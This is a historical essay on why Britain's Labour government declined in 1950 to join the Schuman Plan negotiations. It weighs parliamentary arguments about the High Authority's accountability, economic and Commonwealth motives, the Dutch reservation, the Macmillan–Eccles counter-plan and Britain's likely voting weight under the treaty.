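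This explains why Labour ministers felt the difficulty strongly, but it did not make the difficulty impossible to overcome. French ministers were also responsible for state-owned mines, and they had still proposed the plan.

The objection was weaker for steel, which private owners still ran in June 1950. Voters had some influence over the industry through the government's planning, but none over the boards of directors. Edelman criticised the High Authority, yet he thought it a singular merit of the plan that industrialists concerned with profit would no longer plan European steel by themselves. Harold Davies, another Labour member, recalled a steel cartel of the 1930s. By his account, it controlled 45% of world output and no government could control it. If the plan failed and a new cartel took its place, steelworkers would again depend on people they had not elected.

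The Conservatives also had a difficulty, because they opposed nationalising steel but were willing to consider an international authority over it. Churchill answered that the Schuman proposals did not affect ownership, and that his party had always accepted a proper degree of government supervision. Geoffrey Bing, a Labour lawyer, objected that Conservatives had attacked the Steel Bill for leaving the new board too free from Parliament, and were now ready to hand the industry to an authority responsible to nobody. This was a fair criticism of the opposition, but it did not show that the government's argument was sound.

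### Was the Coal Board any different?

The members of the National Coal Board were also appointed, not elected, and they managed the whole coal industry. If the objection to the High Authority was simply that nobody had elected its members, the government had already created a body with the same fault.

The Coal Board was accountable through a minister. Under the Act of 1946 the minister appointed its members and could give it general directions on matters that affected the national interest. The Board needed his approval for the broad lines of large investment programmes, and it had to publish an annual report, which he laid before Parliament. Voters who disliked what was happening in the coalfields could elect a different government, which could give new directions, appoint different people when terms ended, or change the Act.

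Day-to-day control was much looser. Hynd told the Commons that members could question a minister about the daily activities of the nationalised industries. Opposition members shouted, "They are not answered", and Hynd conceded that there were "certain limitations". Ministers commonly refused to answer questions about daily management, saying it was the Board's business. A miner whose pit the Board decided to close might therefore have got little more help from his member of Parliament than if the High Authority had made the decision.

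The comparison does not refute the government's argument, but it changes the second step. British practice required that someone whom the voters could remove be able to appoint, direct and, if necessary, replace the people who ran a basic industry. Those people did not have to answer directly to the voters, or even for each decision. The High Authority did not meet this requirement in June 1950, since Schuman had promised only some means of appeal and a report by a United Nations observer.

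Ministers were making two complaints. The first was that nobody would control the High Authority, which a treaty could fix by giving an assembly or a council power over it. The second was that British voters, acting through their own government, would not control it. That could not be fixed while the Authority remained supranational, because six or seven electorates cannot each have the final say. Even with an elected European parliament supervising its every decision, the Authority could have closed a Welsh pit against the wishes of every British member of that parliament.

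In his speech, Attlee moved between two complaints: that the authority would be unaccountable, and that it could overrule a national government. His phrase "responsible to nobody" expressed the first and was the more damaging in debate. The second explains his preference for bodies like the OEEC, where a government could instruct its delegate to refuse. It applies to supranational control of any kind, however democratic, and needed a stronger defence than Attlee gave it. He would have had to explain why one country's voters should decide alone on matters that also affected employment and security in other countries.

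### The case for independence

David Eccles, a Conservative who had been in France when Schuman made his announcement, argued that the authority's independence was the plan's main advantage. Members of the existing intergovernmental agencies, he said, represented national policies and had no power to decide anything for the common good. Reaching decisions this way was already hard among wartime allies and friendly neutrals, and he thought it would be harder with Germany included. He argued that the new authority had to be binding so that Frenchmen and Germans would "speak and act, not as Frenchmen and Germans, but as Europeans".

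On this view, members whom governments could instruct would have brought national quarrels into the Authority. Cripps countered with the example of the European Payments Union, a system for settling debts across currencies that the members of the OEEC had just negotiated. He thought they could agree only because every government had to compromise or accept failure. If a supranational body had imposed a scheme on Britain by majority vote without prior discussion, he said, Britain would have had to leave. Eccles considered the negotiation a failure because Britain had insisted on removing every useful provision for joint action on monetary policy.

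Both men were right about the veto, which made agreements easier for governments to accept but also let a reluctant government weaken them. How much independence the High Authority needed depended on how much discretion it would have. If it applied precise rules, it would resemble a court, and few people think judges should take instructions from ministers. But if it could decide freely which regions should produce steel, it would be making economic policy, where the demand for political control is much stronger. The French had promised on 30 May that the treaty would limit and define the Authority's powers, but in June no one could say how narrowly.

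### Eden's comparison with atomic energy

Eden replied on 26 June that the government had already accepted a much stronger supranational authority. After talks in November 1945, Attlee and the American and Canadian governments had issued a joint declaration in favour of a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The commission's work led to a proposal for an International Atomic Development Authority. As Eden described it, this body would own, manage and operate dangerous facilities, and own nuclear fuels and their raw materials. It could grant or withhold licences for atomic research, and inspect countries to prevent secret work.

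Eden said that Attlee's government had accepted this idea, as had every other member of the Security Council at the time except the Soviet Union and Ukraine. The Russians had repeatedly objected that it meant surrendering sovereignty. Eden asked whether it had not instead been a merger or extension of sovereignty, in a cause that had to come before national rights.

Cripps answered that the atomic body was intergovernmental because governments could instruct their representatives on it. This was a weak reply, because an agency that owned and ran atomic plants would have needed managers who took decisions without consulting every member government. The power to instruct a delegate is also not a veto, since other members can outvote him. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan for the authority in 1946, had insisted that no country should be able to use a veto to escape punishment for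 breaking the rules. Such an authority would have been supranational, as Eden said.

The government could have pointed to stronger differences between the atomic energy authority and the one proposed for coal and steel. Atomic energy employed few people in Britain, so its authority could not have put a coalfield's miners out of work or disrupted the whole economy. The powers had also worked out the atomic scheme through a commission before anyone had to sign a treaty, much as Bevin wanted for coal and steel. The Soviet Union then rejected the scheme and the authority was never created, so Britain's acceptance had never been tested in practice.

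The most important difference was the danger each authority was meant to prevent. National control of atomic weapons was itself the threat, and one large country outside the system could defeat its purpose. The Schuman Plan was also meant to prevent war, as Eden stressed, but a war between France and Germany, which could tie their industries together without British coal. Eden still thought British membership necessary, because Germany would otherwise dominate the partnership.

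The two cases are therefore alike in the power that states would have given up, but less alike in what Britain stood to lose and in how much the purpose depended on British participation. Eden's comparison still weakened the ministers' objection somewhat, because it showed that they did not believe control over a vital industry must always remain with people who answer to national voters. They had been willing to give it up for a sufficiently important purpose. They then needed to explain why peace between France and Germany did not justify a similar sacrifice, and calling the authority "responsible to nobody" could not explain that.

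### What the treaty changed

The treaty that the Six signed in April 1951 answered much of the complaint that nobody would control the High Authority. It created an Assembly of 78 delegates, whom the national parliaments could choose from among their own members. The Assembly could question the High Authority, debate its annual report, and force all its members to resign by a two-thirds vote of censure on that report. This gave Attlee's yearly meeting of legislators a power of dismissal, but it still could not direct policy or remove individual members, and Edelman's doubts about such occasional supervision remained reasonable.

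The High Authority needed the agreement of a Council of Ministers, with one minister from each government, for some of its most drastic measures, including production quotas in a serious slump. Ministers who answered to their own parliaments therefore had a say in the decisions most likely to put people out of work. But the High Authority could take many other decisions without the Council's agreement, and the Council itself could often decide by majority.

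A Court of Justice supplied the means of appeal that Schuman had left undefined. Governments could ask it to annul decisions that exceeded the High Authority's powers or broke the treaty, and firms could challenge decisions that concerned them. The judges could not normally replace the Authority's assessment of the economic situation with their own. A government could also use a special procedure if it believed the Authority was causing fundamental and persistent disturbances in its economy, a danger close to the one Cripps had feared. The treaty gave the Authority no general power to order a mine to close.

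These provisions did not give British ministers the control over the High Authority that they had over the Coal Board. Governments could not instruct the High Authority's members, and the treaty forbade the members to accept instructions. British delegates would have been a minority in the Assembly. Parliament could amend the Coal Industry Nationalisation Act whenever a majority supported the change, but the treaty was to last fifty years and had no provision for a member state to withdraw.

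## Was supranational authority the real reason?

Ministers told the Commons that they could not commit Britain in advance to an authority that answered to nobody. They also had economic, diplomatic and party reasons for staying out. Most of these reasons supported the same decision, so speeches defending the refusal cannot show which mattered most. Better evidence comes from papers that officials wrote before France formally stated its condition on 25 May, and from moments when the motives would have led to different decisions.

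### The economic assessments of May 1950

In the paper that the Cabinet Office circulated on 11 May, the Treasury expected a Franco-German authority to harm British coal somewhat. France would probably buy more German coal and less British, and German export prices would fall faster. Exports of coke, especially to Scandinavia, might suffer more. But Britain was already short of coal to export, so its exports depended more on how much it could spare than on foreign demand. The Treasury thought that if Britain joined, British coal would still keep its home market despite continental competition.

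Six days later, Schumacher noted that France had imported 1.36 million tons of British coal in the first eleven months of 1949. This was 8.5% of French coal imports, excluding the Saar, and about 7% of the 19 million tons that Britain exported in the same period. He doubted that France would be willing or able to keep out even this modest amount. France and Germany still disagreed sharply about steel. The Germans resented a limit that held their output to just over 60% of the 1938 level, while the French were trying to double theirs. Schumacher did not think a joint authority would settle this, and he saw no alarming commercial danger to British coal in staying out.

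Wages were another difficulty, because Schuman wanted to equalise as well as improve workers' living conditions. In Britain, employers and unions settled pay by collective bargaining, and the Treasury feared that the High Authority would interfere with this. Money that could have raised British miners' pay might go to miners abroad instead. Schumacher thought it impossible to settle the wages of coal and steel workers internationally while everyone else's were settled nationally. But the Treasury did not consider equal wages a necessary part of the plan, so Britain could have opposed them without opposing the High Authority.

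The Treasury was more worried about steel. It concluded that in the long run a Franco-German authority would hurt the British steel industry more than unrestrained German competition would. It also saw that Britain could obstruct the plan by refusing to change the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, although this would be politically difficult without American support. The agreement's most-favoured-nation rule required a country that lowered a duty for one member to lower it for all, so the plan's members would break this rule if they abolished coal and steel duties only among themselves.

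British ministers rejected the French formula but welcomed the plan and encouraged France and Germany to go ahead, which suggests that commercial fears did not decide the matter. A government concerned mainly with its steel industry would have had good reason to obstruct the plan, or to accept the formula so that it could influence the terms.

The economic risks also depended on the High Authority's powers. The Treasury thought British steel might benefit from an arrangement, like the pre-war cartel, that would buy from each country in proportion to its capacity and protect producers from dumping. But it feared an authority strong enough to move production to the cheapest sites. This economic reason for wanting a weak authority overlapped with the political objection to a strong one. The Treasury had no time to consider whether Britain should join. The Committee of Officials, in its advice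 on 2 June, called the main issues "really political".

### The Commonwealth and sterling

Makins (1950) saw the Commonwealth as a reason for caution, but not as a bar to membership. On 19 May, before France had made any formal approach, he advised Bevin in *Note from Roger Makins to Ernest Bevin* that the proposals were too undeveloped for Britain to accept in principle, especially given its "special geographical and Commonwealth considerations". But he also wanted Britain to take part in the discussions, in the hope that it could join the authority or associate itself with it in some way.

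*European Unity*, a pamphlet by the Labour Party's National Executive Committee that appeared in mid-June 1950, made a much stronger case. It said that Britain was closer to Australia and New Zealand than to Europe in every respect except distance. The Commonwealth economies complemented Britain's, whereas those of Western Europe competed with one another. Britain was also banker to the sterling area, a group of countries that traded with one another in pounds.

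Like Cripps, the committee used the European Payments Union as its example. It thought an early version of the union, which all the other European governments had been willing to accept, would have been fatal to Britain's position as banker. A majority vote would have forced Britain to wreck either the sterling area or its cooperation with Europe. The committee was using an interest outside Europe to make a general case against supranational decisions.

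It is less clear that the Commonwealth was an obstacle to joining a coal and steel scheme. At the 2 June meeting of the Cabinet (1950), someone wanted to consult the other Commonwealth members first, but none of the three decisions ministers then took provided for this. Ministers seem to have cared about the Commonwealth more because it was part of their idea of Britain's place in the world than because they expected its governments to object.

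Some Conservatives shared this concern. The Spectator (1950) reported on 23 June that neither Eden nor Leo Amery, a veteran champion of the Empire, had been able to convince a group of them that European union was compatible with Commonwealth interests.

### The tie with the United States

British officials set out their priorities shortly before Schuman's announcement in a brief of 21 April, *The general approach in bipartite conversations with the American delegation* (1950), in Documents on British Policy Overseas. They wrote that the Americans had approached Britain as a partner on the most general questions of policy for the first time since the war, and officials wanted to make the most of this. They believed that Western Europe could not provide for its own security, even with the Commonwealth, and that closer unity within Europe would last only inside the Atlantic alliance. They also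 thought that only Britain could give Western Europe a lead it would follow in peacetime.

The State Department had suggested 9 and 10 May for Bevin and Acheson to agree on the basis of the Anglo-American partnership. Schuman announced his plan on 9 May. It offered Britain a place as one of several members of a European organisation, just as British officials hoped to confirm their country's standing as Washington's main partner.

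But Washington did not want Britain to stay out. Bruce (1950), in *Telegram from David Bruce to Dean Acheson*, reported from the American embassy in Paris on 31 May that Britain would evidently not sign the declaration as drafted. On 4 June he wrote again, regretting the British decision and urging the United States to reaffirm its support for the plan. British ministers had expected this kind of reaction, so if their main aim had been to please the Americans, they would have had a reason to join.

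The American tie probably also influenced the decision by giving ministers an alternative to a closer union with Europe. Hansard records that on 13 June, the day Attlee explained the refusal to the Commons, the government told the Lords that the Atlantic Community would require each country to surrender "in an unprecedented degree" its ability to do as it pleased, and that Britain would be in the forefront. Ministers were therefore willing to promise a large loss of freedom when the United States was to be a partner. But the promise bound them less than it seemed to, because the Atlantic alliance worked by agreement between governments and Britain could still refuse a decision.

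### *European Unity* and the wish for a socialist Europe

Work on Labour's pamphlet began long before Schuman's proposal, according to Time's *Very, Very Sticky*. Hugh Dalton, the Minister of Town and Country Planning and a former Chancellor, was its chief author. The text went to the printers in May, before the Cabinet rejected the French terms, so Dalton's committee cannot have written it to justify that decision. It is therefore useful evidence of what leading party members already thought.

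The Labour Party committee believed that governments had to control their economies to maintain full employment, and it rejected a European union based on free markets. It also opposed a European parliament with power over national legislatures. Socialists held only a quarter of the seats in the Consultative Assembly of the Council of Europe, which could make recommendations but not laws. The committee expected any representative European authority to have a permanent anti-socialist majority, and wrote that no socialist government could submit to such an authority.

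The pamphlet was more favourable to the Schuman Plan than Time suggested when it reported a violent rejection. The committee called the proposal historic and saw it as a chance to fill "the greatest gap in European economic co-operation". It had long regarded international planning of iron and steel as the key to economic unity, but it feared that private industrialists would turn the plan into another cartel. It wanted public ownership of the basic industries because a government could stop a private firm from investing but could not make it invest during a slump. It also insisted that governments, rather than a supranational body, play the decisive part.

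Few readers abroad noticed these distinctions. The pamphlet came out on the morning of 13 June, a few hours before Attlee was to assure the Commons that Britain wanted to help the plan succeed. The Spectator's *At Westminster* (1950) described him as "flushed and testy" under questioning. According to Time, he had written notes on an early draft and then forgotten about it, and party headquarters had not told him the publication date. He told members that the timing was unfortunate and that the pamphlet was not government policy, but he could not say whether he had read it or approved of it.

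The reaction was worse in Paris. The Irish diplomat Cornelius Cremin reported on 14 June that the French press objected above all to the pamphlet's opposition to the Schuman Plan (*Extract from a letter from Cornelius C. Cremin to Frederick H. Boland*, 1950). Schuman called it "a brutal decision". Paul Hoffman, who ran the Marshall aid programme, spoke of "deplorable isolationism". According to Time, British Embassy officials gave a lunch for French journalists and tried to distinguish between what ministers said as ministers and what they said for their party. One official admitted afterwards that they had failed to convince the journalists.

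Attlee's disclaimer was correct, but the pamphlet may have reflected his party's feelings better than his statement did. The Spectator reported that some Labour members were saying much the same as the pamphlet in private. It also reported a claim that the pamphlet's passages on Europe would win a large majority at a party conference.

Even so, socialism does not explain the refusal by itself. French Socialists supported the plan, and some wanted to compromise with Britain to bring it in later. Dalton's committee wrote that even a Conservative government would have to keep economic controls, because Britain could not earn enough dollars to pay for its imports. A motive peculiar to Labour also cannot explain why the Conservatives did not take Britain into the Community after they returned to office in October 1951, although they faced a somewhat different choice because the Six had already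 signed the treaty.

### The unions and the Durham miners

The best-known explanation of the refusal is a remark attributed to Morrison: "The Durham miners won't wear it." According to the BBC's *The European Coal and Steel Community turns 60*, he said this to civil servants who had tracked him down at dinner at The Ivy, a London restaurant.

The BBC gives no source for the story. Brook did not record the remark in the minutes of 2 June, which mention employment in general but neither miners nor trade unions. The setting would fit the evening of 1 June, when the French deadline reached London and officials needed a quick answer. But a restaurant conversation would not have been minuted, so the story must rest on someone's recollection, which is weaker evidence than the papers of the time. The story also does not make clear what the miners would have refused to accept, which could have been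 pit closures, changes to their wages or foreign control as such.

The Treasury's paper gives a more mixed picture of the unions. The Treasury expected organised labour in Britain to favour the French proposal. It thought the National Union of Mineworkers would probably support raising low wages on the continent, at least in theory, both on principle and because it would help British coal to compete. It also knew that the main international confederation of non-communist unions wanted something similar. But it seriously doubted that British workers would accept sending abroad money that could have raised their own pay.

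Ministers may still have feared the miners' reaction, and their small majority gave them reason to. But Brook recorded no report of the union's views on 2 June. Concern about the miners could have strengthened the case for refusing, but there is little sign that their union caused the refusal.

### Resentment at the French method

The French approach annoyed people in London. Makins wrote on 19 May that Britain would have to help the French "out of the mess into which they have landed themselves". The Cabinet wanted France to know that it was surprised at such "summary treatment". On 28 June, according to Hansard, a member of the House of Lords regretted that "a very eminent person" had accused Schuman of petty revenge for receiving only 48 hours' notice when Britain devalued the pound in 1949.

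The government had asked to join the talks despite its anger at French secrecy. Even after the French deadline, ministers proposed a meeting in Paris, which they would hardly have done if they had mainly wanted to punish the French. The deadline's practical effect was to leave the Cabinet a single afternoon to question its officials' advice.

Lord Brand, a banker who supported the government's position, attributed the disagreement to national ways of thinking. According to Hansard, he told the Lords that the French always went from principles to details, while the British tended to go from details to principles. This describes the exchange of notes well, although the Committee of Officials had seen a substantive disagreement behind the notes.

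### How historians divide

Alan Milward, the official historian of Britain's relations with the Community up to 1963, thought that postwar governments followed a considered national strategy of using Britain's remaining advantages, such as the Commonwealth, sterling and its tie with Washington, to secure a lasting place in a worldwide economic system. Western Europe was part of this strategy but not its centre.

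There is good evidence that Britain had such a strategy before the Schuman Plan. In January 1949 senior officials advised that Britain should help Europe to recover but accept only a limited liability there. They said it should not weaken itself so much that it would no longer be a useful ally to the United States if Europe collapsed, or agree to cooperation that surrendered sovereignty and could not be reversed. Ministers approved this policy sixteen months before France asked for a prior commitment, and the brief of April 1950 took the same line. The Committee of Officials therefore had grounds for calling its advice settled policy.

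*Broker or Brakeman?* (Uz Hançarlı, 2018) surveys several other historians who see less calculation. Anne Deighton argued that both parties looked down on the continent and feared losing sovereignty, and that Britain lost the initiative in Europe as a result. Edmund Dell, a former Labour minister, judged the refusal a failure that affected all of Britain's postwar history. John W. Young and Bevin's biographer Alan Bullock judged the 1950 decision less harshly. They thought Britain missed its real opportunity between 1955 and 1957, when it stayed out of the talks that led to the common market.

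Drawing on Christopher Lord, Uz Hançarlı writes that the French invitation asked governments only to agree not to discuss any alternative to supranationalism at the conference, not to accept it in advance. The French explained their position in similar terms. If this reading is right, ministers may have exaggerated what France was asking of them. But they objected to declaring the aim at all, even without a legal commitment, so a clearer French explanation might not have changed their minds.

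The argument that Britain acted hastily and misjudged the situation is stronger when applied to the consequences of refusing. The officials who advised the Cabinet on 2 June expected that Britain could still take part in some way later. But Schumacher had warned on 17 May that if France and Germany set up the scheme by themselves, they would take it so far that Britain could not join later without demanding large changes. He believed that Britain would force the others to be realistic about the powers they handed over if it declared itself ready to be a founder member. He also thought the political consequences of staying out "might be very serious and disturbing".

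Schumacher was writing for the Coal Board, and Brook recorded no similar warning in the Cabinet's discussion. The two historical accounts are therefore compatible. Ministers had a strategy of avoiding an irreversible commitment to Europe, and they applied it without seriously examining whether the plan had changed what Britain would lose by staying out.

Uz Hançarlı puts more weight on party rivalry, arguing that the hostile style of British politics contributed to the refusal. But the main parliamentary debate came more than three weeks after the Cabinet had decided, so it could at most have made the decision harder to reverse. Her survey also contains evidence of agreement between the parties. Sue Onslow found that the Conservatives used the plan to attack the government, although many of them believed they would have followed the same policy in office. *The Economist* wrote at the time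 that the resemblances between the two front benches were more striking than the differences.

### How much the objection explains

The complaint that nobody had elected the High Authority seems to have played little part in the decision itself. On 11 May the Treasury described the Authority's members as independent people whom governments would choose, and did not object. It worried that a government without control over coal and steel would lose some of its power to act in almost every other field. Schumacher had the same concern. On 2 June ministers cited their duty to Parliament and the public as a reason not to accept a principle in advance, but Brook recorded no complaint about unelected members.

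*European Unity* opposed even an elected European authority, on the grounds that Europe's voters would choose an anti-socialist majority. Two weeks after the pamphlet appeared, Attlee and Cripps were attacking the High Authority because it would not answer to voters. The two arguments do not strictly contradict each other, but in practice they ruled out any European body, elected or unelected, that could overrule a British government.

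This objection to being overruled was much more important. It was government policy before the Schuman Plan existed, it continued after a change of governing party, and it underlay many of the economic and Commonwealth arguments. But it was not absolute. Makins hoped that Britain might join, and the Committee of Officials did not exclude "some surrender of sovereignty". Bruce reported that one group of French politicians believed Britain would not give up the kind of sovereignty the plan required, then or in the near future. They were right about the immediate outcome but more certain than the British papers justify.

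The objection to supranational authority also cannot explain why Britain refused what six other governments accepted, since the High Authority would have had the same power over all of them. The officials answered that the other countries were in a different position, both politically and economically. Britain had the Commonwealth, the sterling area and the prospect of a special partnership with the United States, and its ministers believed that these gave it a future outside a West European union. The Dutch also had doubts about the High Authority, but they joined the talks in Paris with a reservation.

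## Could Britain have joined the talks and kept its freedom to leave?

Eden and Churchill argued that Britain could have accepted the French communiqué as the Dutch did, with a warning that it might change its mind. This was the strongest criticism of the refusal at the time, because ministers could have attended the talks without approving of the High Authority that other governments would design there.

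### The Dutch reservation

Eden and Cripps read different versions of the Dutch reservation to the Commons on 26 June, according to Hansard. Cripps quoted from what he called the original acceptance, in which the Netherlands noted that the communiqué involved accepting certain principles and that it would therefore "reserve its right to go back on the acceptance of these principles" during the negotiations, "in the event of their proving impossible to translate into practice". In Eden's version, the Dutch could go back on their acceptance if "the application of these principles raises serious objections in practice". The opposition's motion had a third wording, under which Britain would keep its freedom of action if the discussions showed the plan "not to be practicable".

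Cripps's wording allowed a government to withdraw only from a scheme that would not work. Sydney Silverman, a Labour backbencher, told the House the next day that such a right meant nothing, because nobody could put an unworkable plan into practice, so there would be nothing to withdraw from. According to Hansard, he was worried about a plan that proved "only too practicable and undesirable". An authority that efficiently closed Welsh pits would have been such a plan. Eden's wording would have allowed withdrawal in that case, since the loss of a coalfield is a serious objection in practice. But none of the three versions allowed a government to reopen the question of whether there should be a High Authority at all, which British ministers wanted to keep open.

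The Dutch reservation had little legal importance. France had already confirmed that only a signed and ratified treaty would bind anyone, so any government could leave the talks when it liked. But the reservation put a warning on the record, which would protect the Dutch against a charge of bad faith if they left.

### The case for taking part

Eden thought Britain would risk less by joining the talks and having to withdraw than by staying away. He said he would enter discussions that might lead to a binding authority, provided that the conditions and safeguards were satisfactory. He also asked the government to reconsider at once, because he understood that the French had just given the Six a working draft that was open to amendment. Clement Davies, the Liberal leader, who had signed the motion with Eden, went further, replying "Certainly" when asked whether his party would bind itself to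 the commitments France wanted.

Churchill relied on the French note of 30 May, arguing that once France had given its assurance about ratification, Britain should have replied in much the same way as the Dutch. If British delegates proved "too weak or too facile" to defend the country's interests, he said, Parliament could still reject the result. According to Hansard, he would have refused an authority that could tell Britain to stop producing coal and steel and grow tomatoes instead, but he asked why Britain should not "be there to give the answer".

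Churchill compared the High Authority with the wartime command under General Eisenhower. Britain had placed its armies under that command for limited purposes, but nobody would have allowed Eisenhower to decide which British units to disband. Churchill thought Britain could have insisted on a similar limit when the conference discussed closing coalfields, and refused to agree to the whole scheme without it.

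Eden and Churchill both expected Britain's size to help. Eden said that the more a country contributed, the more influence it would have in the discussions, and that countries with little to put into the pool had most to fear from it. He thought Britain would have a very strong claim to votes in proportion to its output, and he did not believe the other members would gang up on it. Churchill was also concerned about lower wages on the continent. British delegates could have pressed for these to rise towards the British level, whereas the Six alone might settle on terms that helped them undercut British exports. He also said that British steel industry leaders wanted to take part.

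Their most serious argument was about Germany. Eden feared that Germany would dominate a partnership with France and might then try to become neutral between the Soviet Union and the West. Churchill said that France and Britain had to act together because Germany was so much stronger than France alone. He thought a neutral Western Europe would be a disaster second only to war. North Korea had invaded the South the day before the debate opened, and The Spectator reported that Attlee began his closing speech by reading President Truman's statement on the invasion. The French government also feared German strength, but it expected a binding High Authority to contain it and was prepared to go ahead without Britain. So although the danger was a reason for Britain to join, it also discouraged France from weakening the Authority to bring Britain in.

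The Spectator's *The Commons and Schuman* (1950) judged that the real difference between the parties was narrow. It argued that Britain could have entered the talks with ample safeguards and decided for itself whether the final scheme was workable. It conceded that a government could not honestly accept the French terms and then reject the treaty only because it created a supranational authority. But it doubted that the treaty would contain no other grounds for refusal, which came close to advising the government to look for a pretext.

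### The government's reply and the vote

Cripps argued that the Dutch course was more dangerous for Britain because of its size. By his figures, the Netherlands produced one-fortieth of the coal and one-150th of the steel, while Britain produced half the coal and a third of the steel. He said the other countries could carry on if the Dutch withdrew, but if Britain had joined, they would have planned everything around its output. He also doubted that France would have accepted such a reservation from Britain. Churchill asked whether the French had not said they would accept the terms of the motion, and Cripps answered that the government had received no such message.

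Nobody tested this, because Britain never offered to accept the principle and keep a right to retract, as the Dutch had.

Attlee said it was better to say frankly where one stood than to go into a conference "under false colours". According to Hansard, he expected other countries to accuse Britain of destroying confidence between nations if it joined with reservations and then found it could not put the principles into practice. The Cabinet had reached much the same conclusion on 2 June.

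This was a good reply if the government had already decided against a binding authority, because joining the talks would then have been a pretence. But ministers had declared in their communiqué of 3 June that they neither accepted nor rejected the principle. The reply was weaker for an undecided government, which could have told the French it was undecided and taken the Dutch position without deceiving anyone. Attlee was also comparing the harm of a later withdrawal, which might never happen, with harm that had already begun. The Dutch did not have to withdraw. They pressed in Paris for a council of ministers to check the High Authority, obtained one, and signed the treaty.

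The government defeated the motion by 20 votes but carried its own amendment by only 13. The amendment also approved ministers' readiness to take "a constructive part" in the conversations. According to the division lists, the difference came from six Conservatives, including Enoch Powell, and the Liberal Rhys Hopkin Morris, who voted against the amendment but had not supported the motion. The six were presumably the Conservative abstainers whom The Spectator counted. Part of the opposition was therefore unwilling to ask for Dutch terms, even when nearly everyone else on its side voted to do so.

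### The Macmillan–Eccles plan

Six weeks later, leading Conservatives set out the kind of scheme they would have wanted. David Eccles and the future prime minister Harold Macmillan, both delegates to the Consultative Assembly of the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, tabled a motion there with eight others on 8 August (Boothby, Eccles and colleagues (1950), in *International control of the European coal and steel industries (Schuman Plan)*). Eight of the ten signatories were British, most of them Conservatives, and the other two came from Sweden and Norway. The signatories wanted the Six to consider their proposals because they believed more countries could join on this basis.

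The plan still provided for a coal and steel authority, but placed it under a Ministerial Committee on which each member state would have one vote. The committee would appoint the authority, whose members would come from employers, trade unions and consumers and sit under an independent chairman. The authority would choose one executive board for coal and another for steel. It would decide by simple majority, with each member's voting power in proportion to his country's production and consumption.

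For the first five years, a country could appeal to the Ministerial Committee against any decision it thought harmful to its basic economic, social or strategic policy. The ministers would need a two-thirds vote to confirm the decision. If the decision affected only one country, that country's minister could veto it. The members would later review this rule in the light of experience.

If the authority had decided to cut production at a South Wales colliery, and only Britain was affected, the British minister could have vetoed the decision alone. If it had instead moved steel production from Sheffield to the Ruhr, Germany would have had an interest too, and the veto would not have applied. Five of the committee's seven ministers would then have had to confirm the decision, so Britain could have blocked it with the help of two others.

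If the authority set a country's output below the level in the country's own programme, the government could also buy the difference and stockpile it, but could not sell the stock within five years without permission. A levy on the mines and works that gained from closures elsewhere would help pay for the social consequences. Any member could leave on twelve months' notice, a right the Treaty of Paris did not give.

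Eccles told the Commons in June that the High Authority's independence was its main advantage, but in August he put his name to a plan that drew the authority's members from interested groups and let ministers overrule them. Labour's Maurice Edelman had already suggested a body of employers, trade unions, consumers and governments as a compromise between the French authority and the OEEC. Politicians in both parties who wanted Britain to take part were therefore looking for a weaker body.

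The plan does not prove what a Conservative government would have demanded. Its signatories were not ministers, and they may have expected to bargain. They also accepted majority voting within the authority, which Attlee had attacked. But the veto covered the decisions that British ministers feared most, such as closing a coalfield, and it would have applied during the years when a common market was likely to be most disruptive.

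According to Deschamps, Monnet and Schuman condemned the proposal and it soon failed. On 28 August the Strasbourg assembly passed a resolution in favour of the Schuman Plan instead. The French would not accept a committee of ministers in overall control, but they did not reject everything about the Council of Europe as a model. On 15 August Monnet sent Schuman a memorandum about how the Council's institutions should relate to those of the plan (Monnet, 1950, *Letter from Jean Monnet to Robert Schuman*), and the Council's Consultative Assembly helped to inspire the Community's own Assembly.

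### How much say British output would have earned

Churchill told the House that Britain should certainly not join an authority that failed to fully recognise its great preponderance in coal and steel. The treaty favoured large producers in the Council of Ministers, but only slightly. Under Article 28 (CVCE, 1997), a proposal that needed the Council's agreement had to win an absolute majority of the member states, including at least one that produced 20% or more of the total value of the Community's coal and steel. If the votes were equally divided and the High Authority maintained its proposal after a second reading, the support of two such states was enough.

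Britain would easily have passed this threshold. By Cripps's figures it produced about half of Western Europe's coal and a third of its steel. Its share of the combined value therefore depends on how much of that value was coal. If *w* is coal's part of the total, and prices were similar everywhere, the British share was about:

*w* × 1/2 + (1 − *w*) × 1/3

If coal and steel were worth the same in total, *w* is one half and Britain's share is about 42%. Whatever the value of *w*, the share must lie between 33% and 50%. British steel was cheaper than most continental steel, which would lower the figure somewhat. But even if the total were all steel, the share would fall to 20% only if British prices were half those of the other countries.

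Britain would have had only one vote in seven, despite producing 42% of the output. Its vote would have satisfied the rule about large producers, but so would West Germany's. If the High Authority had proposed production quotas during a slump, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg could have approved them against the votes of Britain, France and Italy, which together produced more than half of the coal and steel. To block the quotas, Britain would have needed the support of either three other countries or every other large producer. It could have vetoed a decision alone only where the treaty required unanimity, and every other member could have done the same.

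British entry would also have changed how the rule applied to France. If Britain's 15.8 million tonnes of steel in 1949 were a third of the total, France's 9.1 million were about 19%, and its share of the coal was smaller still. France would probably have fallen below the threshold unless it could count the Saar's output as its own. It would hardly have accepted losing that position, so the seven governments would have written a different rule. Britain could have used its output to bargain for a better one, as Eden expected, but the Six's formula suggests that the smaller countries would have been reluctant to let production determine the result.

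Output gave a country even less influence in the High Authority itself. Its nine members decided by majority, and no more than two could have the same nationality. The treaty would also have forbidden any British members to take instructions from London. But for the first six years, governments had to agree on eight of the nine members, so Britain could have objected to candidates it distrusted.

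The Macmillan–Eccles plan would have given Britain far more. If the same seven countries had joined and votes on the coal board had been allotted by production alone, Britain would have held just over half of them, since its mines produced slightly more in 1949 than those of the Six and the Saar together. Its share would have been a little lower if consumption had also counted, because Britain exported some of its coal. British members could have come close to deciding European coal policy alone, while a British minister kept a veto over decisions that affected only Britain. The French had good reason to see the plan as more than a technical amendment to their scheme.

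### Would Britain have dissolved the High Authority?

Monnet had refused special terms because he thought they would threaten the plan's supranational character. Churchill said the French suspected that the Labour government might attend only for the purpose of "bringing it to naught", and that its record in the Council of Europe gave them good grounds. Cripps, who disagreed with Churchill on almost everything else in the debate, admitted a similar danger. He said that if Britain had entered the talks and insisted on discussing whether a supranational authority was acceptable, it might have destroyed the first agreement between France and Germany.

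The French proposal was more vulnerable because it was vague. Milward writes that Monnet's team deliberately kept Schuman's statement vague and focused attention on the High Authority, which it presented as a promise of lasting peace with Germany and a first step to a federation. The Authority was therefore the most definite part of the plan, and the part Britain most wanted to change. Objections from a large country to transport rates or the pace of tariff cuts would have caused much less trouble.

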